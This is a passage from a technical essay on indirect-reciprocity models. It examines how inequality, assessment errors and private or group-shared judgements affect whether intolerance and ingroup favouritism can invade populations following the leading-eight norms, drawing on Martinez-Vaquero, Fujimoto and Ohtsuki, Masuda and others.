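The 2014 results showed that intolerance spreads from one subpopulation to the other even when both are equally well off. In an AIP Publishing press release, Martinez-Vaquero calls intolerance "almost unstoppable in the presence of inequality" once it begins to act.

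For Group II, once A is intolerant, a good reputation is worth *b*(1 − *y*)(1 − ε_B) to a member of B, where ε_B is B's own failure rate. B is safe from rare mutants as long as this value exceeds *c*. If *b* is twice *c*, a tolerant majority of 70% is safe when its failure rate is below 29%, and a majority of 90% is safe below 44%. A large, well-off majority can therefore stay tolerant beside an intolerant minority. At this ratio, a subpopulation of half or less has no such guarantee, however rich it is.

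### Whose poverty matters?

In a fully tolerant population, people from both subpopulations help anyone in good standing. A good reputation in Group II is therefore worth *b*(1 − ε) to rich and poor alike, where ε is the overall failure rate. In Group I it is worth slightly more when there is inequality. Bad donors there help everyone, so a good reputation brings extra help only from good donors, who are more often rich.

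As before, no rare mutant can invade as long as a good reputation is worth more than *c*. So when *b* is twice *c*, intolerant mutants cannot invade a tolerant population, even with inequality, unless more than half of all attempts fail. This is hard to reconcile with Martinez-Vaquero's conclusion that inequality helps intolerance even when overall conditions are "not too harsh".

Above the limit, the distribution of wealth does matter. The next table gives payoffs under IIb when A is 30% of the population and 60% of all attempts fail, with *b* = 2 and *c* = 1.

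| Attempts by A that fail | Attempts by B that fail | *G* | Tolerant resident of A | Intolerant mutant in A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 73% | 0.225 | 0.213 | 0.236 |
| 60% | 60% | 0 | 0.250 | 0.236 |
| 90% | 47% | −0.225 | 0.288 | 0.276 |

Intolerance can invade when the population is unequal but not when it is equal, as Martinez-Vaquero found. In this example, though, it invades the minority when the minority is rich, not when it is poor. When 60% of attempts to help fail, a good reputation is worth only 0.8, so each successful act of help loses the helper 0.2 on average. Rich people succeed more often and so lose more, which means they gain more by refusing outsiders. Poor people seldom manage to help anyway, so they gain less by refusing. An intolerant mutant among them also wastes help on many neighbours who failed to help B, because she approves of them but the residents consider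 them bad.

Martinez-Vaquero describes the opposite pattern, in which minorities are vulnerable when they themselves are under high stress. The statement about favouring the subpopulation "targeted by intolerance" would fit the table if it meant B, the people whom intolerant individuals refuse. But elsewhere the paper recommends favouring the subpopulation that is open to invasion, which would make matters worse in this example.

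### Why poor people may help richer outsiders

Martinez-Vaquero also looked at whom people intend to help, regardless of whether they have the means, and found a difference between Ib and IIb. Poor people often fail to help, so many of them have a bad reputation even within their own subpopulation. Under IIb, nobody intends to help a bad recipient, so members of a poor subpopulation intend to help each other less as they become poorer.

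Under Ib, only good donors who meet bad recipients intend to refuse help. If a share *g*_B of a tolerant subpopulation is good, its members therefore intend to help each other with probability 1 − *g*_B(1 − *g*_B). This probability is lowest, at 75%, when half of them are good, and it rises again as more of them become bad. Martinez-Vaquero reports such a turning point and interprets the behaviour as sympathy among the disadvantaged. The behaviour also makes them less able to punish people who deserve a bad reputation.

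The most surprising result concerns a poor, tolerant minority beside a rich, intolerant majority. When A is 70% of the population and *G* is 0.3, members of B who follow IIb intend to help intolerant members of A about three times as often as their own people. Solving the equations for IIb at an overall failure rate of 30% shows how the pattern develops:

| *G* | Attempts by B that fail | B intends to help its own people | B intends to help A |
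|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 82% | 51% |
| 0.15 | 65% | 57% | 70% |
| 0.3 | 100% | 28% | 91% |

In the last row, which is Martinez-Vaquero's example, ε_B is exactly 1, so members of B can never help anyone, while members of A never fail. This is the greatest inequality possible given the population's composition and overall failure rate. The threefold preference therefore describes what members of B intend, though they can never act on it. Under Ib at the same point, every member of B is permanently bad, so they all intend to help everyone but never can.

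The preference also exists under less extreme conditions but is much weaker. At *G* = 0.15, members of B succeed in about a third of their attempts. They help in about 25% of their meetings with members of A and 20% of their meetings with each other.

Members of B favour A because of how its members behave, not because it is rich. They see members of A reliably helping one another, which looks good to a tolerant observer. They also see members of A refuse to help B, but by then B's own failures have given many of its members a bad reputation, and refusing to help a bad person counts as good. If the poor, tolerant people are the majority instead, Martinez-Vaquero finds that they withdraw much of their help from the rich, intolerant minority without changing their strategy.

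Martinez-Vaquero compares this with experiments in which people gave more back to wealthy givers than to poorer ones who had been equally generous. The parallel is loose because the participants responded to how much someone gave, whereas observers in the model see only whether a donor helped.

A person's poverty can harm her reputation even without any labels. Le and Baek (2025), in *Response of social norms to individual differences in error-proneness*, let error rates differ between individuals instead of subpopulations. In their simulations, people more prone to action errors fared worse under six of the leading eight, but the effect was negligible under Stern Judging and IIIb. Each observer in their model keeps her own opinions, which become random under Stern Judging, while under IIIb everyone ends up judged bad. When opinions are shared, as in the 2023 model, failing more often damages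 a person's reputation under those two strategies as well.

### A questionable step in the calculation

The boundaries on Martinez-Vaquero's maps depend on how many people in each subpopulation have a good reputation. For a fully tolerant population, the paper's appendix calculates this as if each subpopulation met only people with its own failure rate. Under IIb, the share of good people in subpopulation *i* would then be

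1/(1 + ε_i).

But tolerant people meet and help members of both subpopulations. Under IIb, a donor becomes bad only when she fails to help a good recipient, and that recipient can come from either side. The share of good people in the whole population is 1/(1 + ε), so in subpopulation *i* it should be

1 − ε_i/(1 + ε).

In the 2014 model, the same step was exact because everyone had the same ε. With unequal rates, it slightly underestimates the share of good people in the richer subpopulation and slightly overestimates it in the poorer one. In the earlier example with *G* = 0.1, the appendix formula gives 94% good people in A and 71% in B, while full mixing gives 95% and 69%.

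It isn't clear which formula Martinez-Vaquero used for each result. The paper reports that, under IIb, the intention to help one's own people changes linearly with *G*, and that the total intention to help in a tolerant population does not depend on inequality. Both statements hold with full mixing but not with the appendix formula. But the result about rich minorities that alternate between tolerance and intolerance fits the appendix formula better.

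Suppose A is a tiny minority and 25% of its attempts fail, compared with 48% of B's. With *b* = 2 and *c* = 1, an intolerant mutant in A earns 0.337. A tolerant resident of A earns 0.325 by the appendix formula but 0.358 with full mixing, so intolerance can invade only in the first case.

When A is already intolerant, the appendix does have tolerant people meeting both subpopulations, so a tolerant mutant can invade whenever fewer than half of B's attempts fail. Each attitude can then invade the other, but only because the paper calculates a tolerant person's reputation in two different ways.

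With full mixing, the overlap disappears when A is tiny. Intolerance enters if more than half of B's attempts fail, and tolerance returns if fewer than half do. A's wealth makes no difference, because its members depend almost entirely on B for help. The alternating minority is therefore the least secure of the paper's results. For larger minorities, researchers would need to recalculate the maps to see whether any overlap remains.

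### Early and late redistribution

Martinez-Vaquero next asked whether moving wealth between the subpopulations could stop intolerance. Redistribution changes ε_A and ε_B but not the overall failure rate. The aim is to reach the "safe region", where intolerance cannot invade either subpopulation of a tolerant population. At some levels of overall stress, no distribution of wealth is safe, so redistribution alone cannot stop intolerance.

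Where a safe distribution exists, early redistribution can prevent intolerance from taking over a subpopulation. Late redistribution can also undo an invasion, though it may take two steps: first to a distribution at which tolerant mutants can re-enter the intolerant subpopulation, and then, if necessary, to the safe region.

In the earlier table's population, where 60% of attempts fail, intolerance can invade A while A is tolerant but rich. A transfer that creates equality raises a tolerant resident's payoff from 0.213 to 0.250. An intolerant mutant still earns 0.236, so intolerance can no longer invade.

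If the transfer comes after A has turned intolerant, making the two subpopulations equal is no longer enough to restore tolerance. A member of A who became tolerant would earn 0.275, while her intolerant neighbours would earn 0.338. Tolerance can return if the transfer goes much further, until 90% of A's attempts fail and only 47% of B's do. A member of A who became tolerant would then earn 0.314, and her intolerant neighbours would earn 0.308.

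In this example, the first step has to shift wealth towards the tolerant majority so that it can reward converts, whereas Martinez-Vaquero describes a shift towards the intolerant minority. Shifting wealth to the majority is also risky, because a good reputation within B is then worth only 0.74 to its members, less than the cost of helping, so B may not stay tolerant while A recovers.

The paper's emphasis on prevention is therefore justified. AIP Publishing's release recommends redistribution early in the spread of intolerance, but the paper itself recommends acting before intolerance enters any subpopulation.

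The model also assumes that redistribution is free, so Martinez-Vaquero calls the results a best case. If collecting and distributing the money used up resources, the overall failure rate would rise, and the population might no longer have a safe distribution to move to. *Inequality, Identity, and Partisanship* also presents redistribution as a remedy, but for mass political polarization.

### Inequality under Group III

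For Group III under inequality, Martinez-Vaquero (2023) reported only intentions to help and did not map invasions. The paper relies on the 2014 result that these strategies keep intolerance out, but Martinez-Vaquero and Cuesta had shown this only for subpopulations with equal stress. Intentions to help are similar to those under Group II but lower overall, especially towards people who have become intolerant. Tolerant people in B refuse to help intolerant members of A more often than under Group II, unless B is very poor. Tolerant people in B treat each other as they did before A changed.

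We can prove the missing result by extending the earlier proof. In Group III, the share of good people is 1 − ε_i in subpopulation *i*, whichever subpopulations its members meet, and 1 − ε overall. The questionable step in the appendix therefore causes no error here. As before, a mutant cannot receive more help than she gives to good people, so her payoff is at most (*b* − *c*)*R*, where *R* is the probability that she successfully helps a good person.

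For a tolerant resident of A, *R* is (1 − ε_A)(1 − ε), and she earns exactly (*b* − *c*)*R*. An intolerant mutant in A helps only members of A, which limits her *R* to *y*(1 − ε_A)². Dividing the second by the first gives

*y*(1 − ε_A)/(1 − ε) = *y* + *G*.

If A makes up 30% of the population and *G* is 0.1, A receives 40% of the population's income, and an intolerant mutant in A earns at most that same percentage of what her tolerant neighbours earn. For a mutant in B, the limit is B's income share, 60%.

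Inequality therefore weakens Group III's protection in the richer subpopulation, because its members lose less by refusing to help outsiders who are seldom in good standing and can seldom help. But as long as people in both subpopulations can sometimes help, each income share is below 1, so intolerance cannot invade a tolerant population at any level of inequality.

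## Does the resistance survive mistaken and private judgements?

The resistance survives only in part. If observers sometimes misjudge a donor but all share the same mistake, IIIa and IIIb still resist intolerance better than the other six strategies, though a benefit above the cost is no longer always enough for them to do so. If each observer judges for herself, cooperation under IIIb collapses, and IIIa holds up only while people mostly agree about one another.

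### Mistakes that everyone shares

The error-free proof relied on the fact that, under Group III, a person who refuses everyone never regains a good reputation. This no longer holds with assessment errors, which occur with probability μ, because a defector sometimes gets a good reputation by mistake. She then usually keeps it until she next refuses a good person, and receives help in the meantime.

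Glynatsi and colleagues give a general formula for the value of a good reputation, *v*, that allows for errors of both kinds. Let *D* be the extra payoff that a good person expects, compared with a bad one, from one turn as recipient and one as donor. Let *S* be the persistence of reputation, meaning how much likelier a good donor is than a bad one to be good after her next turn as donor. The value *v* must equal *D* now plus whatever part of the advantage survives, so *v* = *D* + *Sv*, and

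*v* = *D*/(1 − *S*).

In Group II, *S* is zero, which gives the earlier value of *b*(1 − ε). In Group III, a donor who meets a bad recipient keeps her old reputation, apart from errors, so *S* = (1 − *g*)(1 − 2μ).

Successful help to a good person costs *c* and raises the donor's chance of a good reputation by 1 − 2μ. She should therefore help if (1 − 2μ)*v* is greater than *c*. Glynatsi and colleagues apply this test to all four combinations of reputations, and prove that a strategy is evolutionarily stable exactly when it prescribes the better act in each. For Group III the condition becomes

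*b*(1 − ε)(1 − 2μ)/[1 − (1 − *g*)(1 − 2μ)] > *c*.

For Group II the denominator is 1. With ε = 0.1 and μ = 0.05, about 85% of a Group III population is good, and *b* must be at least 1.07 times *c*. Group II needs 1.23. Substituting the equation for *g* turns the Group III condition into a simpler one:

*b*/*c* > 1 + μ/[*g*(1 − ε)(1 − 2μ)].

Without assessment errors, the last term is zero and the earlier result holds. The next table gives the ratio each group needs at other error rates.

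| Attempts that fail | Wrong judgements | Group I | Group II | Group III |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 1.14 | 1.13 | 1.01 |
| 10% | 5% | 1.25 | 1.23 | 1.07 |
| 30% | 1% | 1.47 | 1.46 | 1.02 |
| 30% | 5% | 1.65 | 1.59 | 1.12 |
| 60% | 1% | 2.59 | 2.55 | 1.06 |
| 60% | 5% | 3.01 | 2.78 | 1.33 |

Glynatsi and colleagues tested only mutants with different action rules and no labels. But their condition also covers intolerant mutants like Ines, because tolerant residents ignore labels when they judge her.

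Below the threshold, an intolerant person from a tiny subpopulation can invade, because she earns almost the same as a defector. With 60% failures, 5% misjudgements and *b* = 1.3*c*, a defector in Group III earns 0.054 and the residents earn 0.051 (taking *c* = 1). The claim that IIIa and IIIb keep intolerance out at every parameter value is therefore true only if nobody misjudges. But the exception is small. At *b* = 2*c*, both strategies keep intolerance out in every row of the table, while Groups I and II fail to do so at 60% failures.

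Glynatsi and colleagues also consider observers who mistake a refusal for help, which might happen if defectors hide what they do. This is the only kind of shared error that separates IIIa from IIIb. A good donor who properly refuses a bad recipient, but is thought to have helped him, keeps her good name under IIIa and loses it under IIIb. This has little effect on the ratio each strategy needs. If observers mistake one refusal in ten for help, on top of the 10% failures and 5% misjudgements above, both need about 1.20, while Group II needs 1.37. Glynatsi and colleagues found that IIIa had the widest stable range of the leading eight across all the errors they tried.

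### How one mistake becomes a lasting disagreement

A mistake that everyone shares harms one person for a while, but a private mistake can set people against each other, because those who disagree about one person will then disagree about everyone who deals with him. Fujimoto and Ohtsuki (2023), in *Evolutionary stability of cooperation in indirect reciprocity under noisy and private assessment*, illustrate this with three people, here called Clara, David and Emil, who start with good opinions of one another.

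David helps Clara. Emil misjudges this and now considers David bad. When Emil next has the chance to help David, he refuses, believing this is right. But Clara and David still consider David good, so when they see Emil refuse to help him, they consider Emil bad.

The quarrel can escalate under the judgements that all of the leading eight share. Clara now refuses to help Emil. She and David approve of the refusal, but Emil considers himself good, so he judges Clara bad too. A single mistake has set Emil against Clara and David, and each side believes it is following the rules.

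The strategies differ in how easily this starts and ends. Suppose that, just after Emil's mistake, Clara helps David before Emil has met him again. To Emil, a good person has helped a bad one. Under Ia, IIa, IIb and IIIa, he still considers Clara good. Under the other four, including IIIb, he now considers her bad too. This judgement made no difference to how a population behaved when everyone shared one opinion, but when opinions are private it affects whether a mistake about one person spreads to the people who help them.

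Once the split is complete, Emil sees Clara's next good turn to David as one bad person helping another. Under Ia, Ib, IIa and IIc, he considers her good for it, so the quarrel can end there. Under IIb, Stern Judging and both Group III strategies, he still considers her bad, and only another error can reconcile them. The rule that nobody earns credit by dealing with bad people protected Group III from intolerant people, but it also keeps this quarrel going.

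In a large population, a mistake usually does less harm. David will soon help someone whom Emil considers good, and under all eight strategies Emil will then judge David good again. Determining whether mistakes are corrected faster than they spread requires calculation.

### The leading eight under private judgement

Hilbe and colleagues simulated the leading eight with private and noisy judgements in 2018, and Fujimoto and Ohtsuki summarise the result as showing that all eight fail to sustain cooperation. In Fujimoto and Ohtsuki's own analysis, some of the eight did better. They attribute the difference to the tests used. The simulations measured how often one strategy takes over a finite population by chance, while their analysis tested whether a rare mutant earns more than the residents.

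In this model, everyone sees every act, but each observer makes her own mistakes. The comparison covers all sixteen rules that use only the donor's act and the recipient's reputation, including two of the leading eight, Simple Standing (IIa) and Stern Judging (IId). With 10% misjudgements, Simple Standing resists all fifteen rivals when *b* is three times *c*. Image scoring invades it when *b* is barely above *c*, and people who approve of everyone, and so help everyone, invade it when *b* is twenty times *c*.

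Stern Judging is never stable. Its followers disagree so much that, on average, half of them consider any given person good, whether she follows the rule or never helps anyone. Defectors therefore receive as much help as cooperators.

The same two researchers then extended the method to all of the leading eight. Fujimoto and Ohtsuki (2023), in *Evolutionary stability of cooperation by the leading eight norms in indirect reciprocity*, tested each strategy against two mutants, unconditional defectors and unconditional helpers. They set the action error at zero or 3%, and let it turn refusals into help as well as the reverse. The results for rare misjudgements divide the strategies along new lines:

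| Strategies | How often residents help | Defectors | Unconditional helpers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ia, IIa, IIb, IIIa | Almost always | Invade only if *b* < *c* | Invade if *b* > 2*c* |
| Ib, IIc | About 80% of the time | Invade at low *b*/*c* | Invade only at higher *b*/*c* than in the first row |
| IId (Stern Judging) | Half the time | Always invade | – |
| IIIb (Judging) | Less than half the time | Invade unless *b*/*c* exceeds about 5 to 10 | – |

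The strategies in the first row are the ones that let a good donor help a bad recipient and keep her good reputation. Observers who disagree about the recipient can still agree that the donor is good, so their disagreement doesn't spread to her reputation. Under Ib and IIc, she becomes bad, but a bad donor can become good again by helping anyone, which stops bad reputations from spreading indefinitely. Stern Judging and IIIb have neither of these features.

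The two strategies that resisted intolerance equally well in the 2014 results are therefore at opposite ends of the table. IIIa also keeps part of its earlier advantage. When misjudgements are rare and help never fails, a defector earns about μ*b* under IIIa, 2μ*b* under Ia and 3μ*b* under IIa and IIb.

When judgements are private, IIIa becomes vulnerable to people who help everyone. A resident who wrongly considers someone bad refuses to help him, and most observers then condemn her. An unconditional helper avoids this risk. She helps more often than the residents do, but she is also in good standing more often, and this advantage outweighs the extra help she gives once *b* is more than twice *c*. In the public model, a high benefit-to-cost ratio could only make a population more resistant to invasion.

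### How much people need to agree

Perret, Krellner and Han (2021), in *The evolution of moral rules in a model of indirect reciprocity*, compared 258 strategies, including every third-order assessment rule, each as resident and as mutant. If nobody makes mistakes, fifteen cooperative strategies are stable at some benefit-to-cost ratio, whatever the initial opinions. With errors, only unconditional defection remains stable.

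Ia, IIa and IIb are among the fifteen, but IIIa and IIIb are not. IIIb is excluded because it judges good people as bad when they help bad people. IIIa does not do this, but it judges too few other acts as good. Perret and colleagues require a stable cooperative rule to move a population towards universal good standing from any initial mixture of opinions, and IIIa fails this requirement.

Fujimoto and Ohtsuki find stable cooperation despite errors, but Perret and colleagues do not, probably because their models differ in how many people witness each act. In Fujimoto and Ohtsuki's model, everyone sees every act, so opinions differ only through mistakes. In Perret and colleagues' model, only a few people see each act, so one person's opinion is almost useless for predicting another's.

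Murase and Hilbe (2024) turn this into a general theory in *Indirect reciprocity under opinion synchronization*. Their central quantity is the probability that one person considers someone good, given that another person does. It is 1 when opinions are shared, and no higher than the average share of good opinions in the population when opinions are independent.

They prove that no cooperative strategy is evolutionarily stable when opinions are independent. Suppose Clara is deciding whether to help David while Emil watches. Her future payoff depends on Emil's opinion of David, but her own opinion tells her nothing about his. Emil sees her help people at random, whether or not he likes them, so she gains nothing from being selective. She should help everyone if helping returns more on average than she gives up, and nobody if it returns less.

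Murase and Hilbe derive the payoffs for rules that ignore the donor's own reputation, but one part of the argument extends to more complex rules such as IIIa and IIIb. Residents cannot tell a mutant who helps at random from another resident, as long as the mutant helps as often as they do. The mutant then earns the same payoff as residents, so mutants of this kind can spread by drift. The proof covers only populations with at most two strategies, so a mixture of Simple Standing and unconditional helpers may still resist defectors, as earlier studies suggested.

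Complete agreement isn't necessary. Solving Murase and Hilbe's equations for Stern Judging, with 2% misjudgements and *b* = 2*c*, shows that the strategy becomes stable once a second person agrees with a first person's good opinion of someone at least 76% of the time. With *b* = 1.2*c*, the threshold rises to 93%. If everyone watches but nobody talks, this agreement is only 50% under Stern Judging, and the strategy is unstable at any ratio of *b* to *c*. Gossip can make even Stern Judging stable. In a model that Murase and Hilbe take from Kawakatsu and colleagues, this happens when people adopt each other's opinions often enough between rounds.

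The next table compares four strategies when 2% of judgements are wrong and help never fails. The middle column comes from Fujimoto and Ohtsuki's two analyses. The other columns come from balancing the verdicts, as in the earlier equation for *g*, first for shared opinions and then for independent ones.

| Share of good opinions | Everyone shares one opinion | Everyone watches, each judges alone | One observer per act |
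|---|---|---|---|
| IIa (Simple Standing) | 98% | 96% | 88% |
| IId (Stern Judging) | 98% | 50% | 50% |
| IIIa | 98% | 96% | 50% |
| IIIb | 98% | Below 50% | 13% |

IIIa depends more on common witnesses than Simple Standing does. With one observer per act and no errors, the share of good opinions under IIIa stays where it started, because the acts that improve reputations exactly balance those that damage them. Misjudgements pull that share towards one half, which is why IIIa is missing from Perret and colleagues' list.

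Frequent mistakes can leave many opinions bad even when everyone sees the same acts. Le and Baek simulated 100 people who all saw every act but misjudged at different rates, from zero to one half. Under IIIa, the share of good opinions again settled at about half.

### Intolerant people among private judges

None of these studies includes labels. Fujimoto and Ohtsuki compare how the leading eight fare against only unconditional defectors and helpers. Perret and colleagues test a far larger set of rivals, but all these rivals treat A and B alike. Martinez-Vaquero and Cuesta included labels but left out misjudgements. Their equations can still be combined with those for private judgement, at least in the two simplest cases.

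When everyone sees every act and errors of both kinds are rare, opinions nearly agree under IIIa. The error-free proof then holds approximately, and an intolerant mutant in A still earns at most about a fraction *y* of a resident's payoff.

But the other groups become vulnerable to intolerance only when help fails often. Fujimoto and Ohtsuki consider action error rates of at most 3%, so their results don't show how IIIa performs under the frequent failures that make its resistance valuable.

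With one observer per act, hardship is ruinous for IIIa. Failed help upsets the balance between good and bad verdicts, and the share *g* of good opinions now satisfies

*g* = μ + (1 − 2μ)*g*(1 − ε*g*).

When 2% of judgements are mistaken, *g* is 50% if help never fails, 29% if 10% of attempts to help fail, and 15% if 60% fail. If no judgements were mistaken, *g* would fall to zero for any failure rate ε above zero.

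The resistance to Ines goes with it. Let A be a tenth of the population, with *b* = 2, *c* = 1, 60% failures and 2% misjudgements:

| | Payoff under IIIa, one observer per act |
|---|---|
| Tolerant resident | 0.062 |
| Intolerant mutant in A | 0.072 |
| Unconditional defector | 0.085 |

With shared and error-free opinions, the same resident had a payoff of 0.16 and the same mutant had a payoff slightly below zero. Here, the mutant can invade because, as in Groups I and II, it helps less than the residents when helping brings the helper no net benefit.

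At this failure rate, helping is worthwhile under IIIa only if *b* exceeds about 3.2 times *c*. The threshold under Simple Standing is 4.6, so IIIa is still harder for defectors to invade, though its followers help each other much less.

A higher benefit doesn't restore the old protection either. It rewards anyone who helps more than the residents do, which sometimes includes intolerant people. When only a tenth of attempts fail and *b* is twice *c*, helping raises the helper's payoff, but IIIa residents think so badly of one another that they try to help just 29% of the people they meet. An intolerant member of a 70% majority tries to help 34%, all from her own group, and earns 0.288 to the residents' 0.264. She earns more because she has a better opinion of her neighbours than they have of each other. Her refusals still lower her payoff, since someone who helped everyone would earn 0.63.

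### Hostile camps without labels

Private judgement can also produce what looks like intolerance in a population where nobody is intolerant. Le and Baek describe Bae and Baek's finding that, under Judging (IIIb), a population in which everyone can observe everyone divides into many antagonistic groups. Members of each group think well of each other and badly of everyone else, and they help only each other.

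This is the quarrel between Emil and his neighbours on a larger scale. Observers using IIIb condemn anyone who helps a person they consider bad, so when members of a camp help each other, they confirm the other camps' low opinion of them. The camps have no labels, and everyone applies the same rule to everyone. An outsider who saw only who refuses whom could easily mistake the result for the intolerance of the 2014 model. But the cause and the remedy are different, because these people would help each other if they could agree on what had happened.

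Le and Baek see one possible advantage in IIIb. In their simulations, with the benefit at twice the cost, people earned less the more often they misjudged others, and among the leading eight this penalty was clearest under IIIb. Most people count as bad under this strategy. A careless observer mistakes some of them for good, helps them, and gets no more help in return than a careful observer does. The norm thus discourages careless judging, but in a population where careful people help hardly anyone. Le and Baek also note that real social networks often divide into camps of this kind, and they take this as a hint that Judging may have some selective advantage.

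### Why generosity doesn't repair the damage

Some forgiveness might help when mistakes lead to undeserved bad reputations. In direct reciprocity, a player who sometimes overlooks a refusal can keep cooperation going despite errors. Schmid, Shati and colleagues (2021), in *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity*, tested two kinds of forgiveness on the leading eight. They are assessment generosity, where an observer sometimes considers a donor good who would be bad under the rule, and action generosity, where a donor sometimes helps when the rule is to refuse.

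The simulation had 90 people. A third followed Ia, a third helped everyone and a third helped nobody. Observers misread 5% of the acts they saw, and generous people departed from the rule 5% of the time. The table shows how followers of Ia came to see each other and the defectors.

| | Consider each other bad | Consider defectors good |
|---|---|---|
| No errors, no generosity | 0% | 0% |
| No errors, generous judgement | 4.1% | 7.2% |
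| Errors, no generosity | 11.6% | 7.5% |
| Errors, generous judgement | 12.5% | 13.9% |
| Errors, generous action | 10.9% | 7.4% |

Generous judgement nearly doubles the share of defectors who pass as good, and it also lowers Ia followers' opinions of one another. If only one observer forgives a defector and her neighbour refuses to help him, as the rule requires, she sees a refusal to help a good person and condemns the neighbour. Private forgiveness thus has the same effect as a private mistake. Schmid and colleagues found the same pattern for all of the leading eight, including IIIa.

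Generous action does less harm, because an extra act of help doesn't change the donor's own opinions, and under Ia it slightly improves how her peers see her. It raised cooperation in a few cases, but when observers made mistakes, cooperation never came close to complete. Schmid and colleagues conclude that generosity would have to be coordinated to work, with everyone forgiving the same people at the same time.

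## Do other definitions of intolerance give the same answer?

Results under other definitions of intolerance only partly match the Group III result. Researchers who use "intolerance" to mean strictness towards wrongdoers have found a similar mechanism, in which defectors cannot invade if they cannot earn a good reputation by refusing to help each other. Researchers who study hostility between groups mostly examine how a whole population comes to favour insiders. This can happen even if nobody is intolerant, and IIIb is especially prone to it.

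### One reputation for a whole group

In the 2014 model, Ines is a rare mutant who judges people by their labels, while her neighbours judge them by their behaviour. *Ingroup favoritism and intergroup cooperation under indirect reciprocity based on group reputation* (Masuda, 2012) instead studies populations in which everyone shares the same rules, and those rules may treat outsiders differently. People know the personal reputation of each member of their own group, but they give every outsider the reputation of the outsider's group. This resembles outgroup homogeneity, the psychological term for the tendency to see outsiders as more alike than they are.

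The population contains infinitely many groups, each of them infinitely large. A share θ of all meetings take place between members of the same group. The norm has three parts:

- how insiders judge a donor who meets another insider
- how insiders judge a donor who meets an outsider
- how outsiders judge the donor's group after she meets someone from another group

Each part can be any of the 16 second-order rules, which gives 16³ = 4,096 norms. Masuda combined them with 16 action rules and checked all 65,536 pairs. Leaving out mirror images, 588 pairs resist every individual mutant and give people a positive payoff. All of them do so under the same condition,

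*b*θ > *c*.

One person cannot change the reputation of an infinitely large group, so outsiders treat her the same whatever she does. Her personal reputation matters only to insiders, who account for a share θ of her meetings. In the 2014 model, a good reputation lost value for the same reason when a tolerant subpopulation faced an intolerant one that would never help it.

Of these pairs, 270 also resist whole groups of mutants with a different action rule and have insiders always helping each other. They lead to three outcomes:

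| Outcome | Number of pairs | How often people help outsiders | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full cooperation | 18 | Always | *b* − *c* |
| Partial favouritism | 12 | Half the time | (*b* − *c*)(1 + θ)/2 |
| Perfect favouritism | 240 | Never | (*b* − *c*)θ |

With *b* = 2, *c* = 1 and 60% of meetings inside groups, the payoffs are 1, 0.8 and 0.6. Favouritism can therefore last even though everyone would earn more without it. Masuda compared settled populations and did not model how they arise, so the number of pairs doesn't measure how likely each outcome is.

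Perfect favouritism requires insiders to condemn a donor who refuses a good insider but excuse one who refuses an outsider. Ines also condemns people who help outsiders, but this isn't necessary. If refusing an outsider doesn't harm a donor's reputation, she already has no reason to help one and incur *c*.

When people use one rule for all three judgements, full cooperation is the only stable outcome, and it requires Simple Standing or Stern Judging. No norm supports both full cooperation and favouritism. Masuda concludes that persuading people to help outsiders is not enough unless they also start judging one another by how they treat outsiders.

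Masuda finds some support for the double standard in experiments in Papua New Guinea, where third parties could punish people for how they treated others. When judging someone from their own group, third parties punished more if the victim was also from that group. But the main finding was that people punish more when the victim belongs to their own group. The model cannot explain this because it has so many groups that an observer almost never belongs to the recipient's group unless the donor does too.

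### Separate opinions in each group

*Groupwise information sharing promotes ingroup favoritism in indirect reciprocity* (Nakamura and Masuda, 2012) shows that favouritism can also arise without a double standard. In its model, everyone has a personal reputation and applies the same rule to insiders and outsiders. The groups differ only in their information, because each group has its own observer, whose opinions all its members adopt. Each observer makes mistakes independently with probability μ.

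Under Stern Judging, a group that wrongly considers someone bad then condemns outsiders who help him, as Emil condemned Clara for helping David. Members of a group share one opinion of everyone, so these mistakes barely affect people's reputations within their own group. But they build up in judgments of outsiders, until each group considers outsiders good only half the time.

Nakamura and Masuda measure favouritism as the probability of helping an insider minus the probability of helping an outsider. When mistakes are rare, this difference is about μ/θ under Simple Standing and ½ − μ under Stern Judging, where μ is the fraction of judgements that are wrong and θ is the fraction of meetings that take place inside groups. If μ is 2% and θ is 50%, the difference is about 4 percentage points under Simple Standing and 48 under Stern Judging.

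Both norms can be stable against unconditional defectors and helpers. Simple Standing is stable if *b* lies between *c* and *c*/(1 − θ). Above that range, people who help everyone can invade, because they avoid condemnation by groups that disagree with their own. For Stern Judging with *M* groups, the main condition is

*b*/*c* > (*M* − 1)(1 + θ)/[1 + (*M* − 3)θ + *M*θ²].

When half of all meetings are within groups, *b*/*c* must exceed 1.5 for two groups and 1.93 for ten. As the number of groups grows, the condition approaches *b*θ > *c*, the condition in Masuda's model. With many groups, a person's good reputation in her own group has hardly any effect on how outsiders treat her.

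Nakamura and Masuda did not study third-order rules, but their equations can be extended to Group III. Let *p* be the share of insiders considered good and *q* the share of outsiders. For IIIa with many groups and no failed help,

*q* = μ + (1 − 2μ)*q*[1 + θ(*p* − *q*)].

The next table compares four strategies when 2% of judgements are wrong and half of all meetings are between members of the same group. Like the original calculation, it treats two groups' opinions of the same person as independent.

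| | Insiders considered good | Outsiders considered good |
|---|---|---|
| Simple Standing (IIa) | 98% | 94% |
| Stern Judging (IId) | 98% | 50% |
| IIIa | 98% | 94% |
| IIIb | 97% | 18% |

As under private judgement, the two Group III strategies differ because IIIb, unlike IIIa, condemns good donors who help someone the observer considers bad. With only two groups, the share of outsiders in good standing under IIIb rises to 39%, still below the figure for Stern Judging.

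IIIa relies on frequent contact within groups. If only a tenth of meetings are within groups, people consider 81% of outsiders good. If none are, the figure falls to 50%, as it did earlier when each act had only one observer.

IIIb therefore keeps Ines out of a population whose members share the same opinion of each person, but it produces strong favouritism when opinions are shared only within groups. Like the hostile camps described earlier, this favouritism would end if the groups agreed about one another.

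### Stereotypes based on behaviour

The groups in these two models exist from the start. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Stereotyping by strategy standing diversifies cooperation patterns in indirect reciprocity*, point to other models in which prejudicial groups emerge and evolve together with cooperation (Whitaker, Colombo and Rand, 2018). In their own model, Wei and colleagues base stereotypes on behaviour rather than labels.

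The standing of a strategy is the share of its followers who have a good reputation. Residents always judge recipients individually. A rare mutant stereotypes with probability ν, which means she ignores the recipient's reputation and relies on the standing of the residents' strategy. When she does, if 95% of residents are good, she treats any resident as good with probability 95%, even one whom everyone knows to be bad.

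Wei and colleagues searched all third-order norms and action rules for stable cooperative pairs, with *b* = 1.5, *c* = 1 and a 2% rate for each kind of error. They found 25 pairs when mutants never stereotype, 44 when ν is 0.2 and 60 when mutants always do. Every pair that was stable without stereotyping remained stable with it. This is to be expected when only the mutants stereotype, since they act on poorer information than the residents they would replace. The result doesn't show what happens when residents stereotype too.

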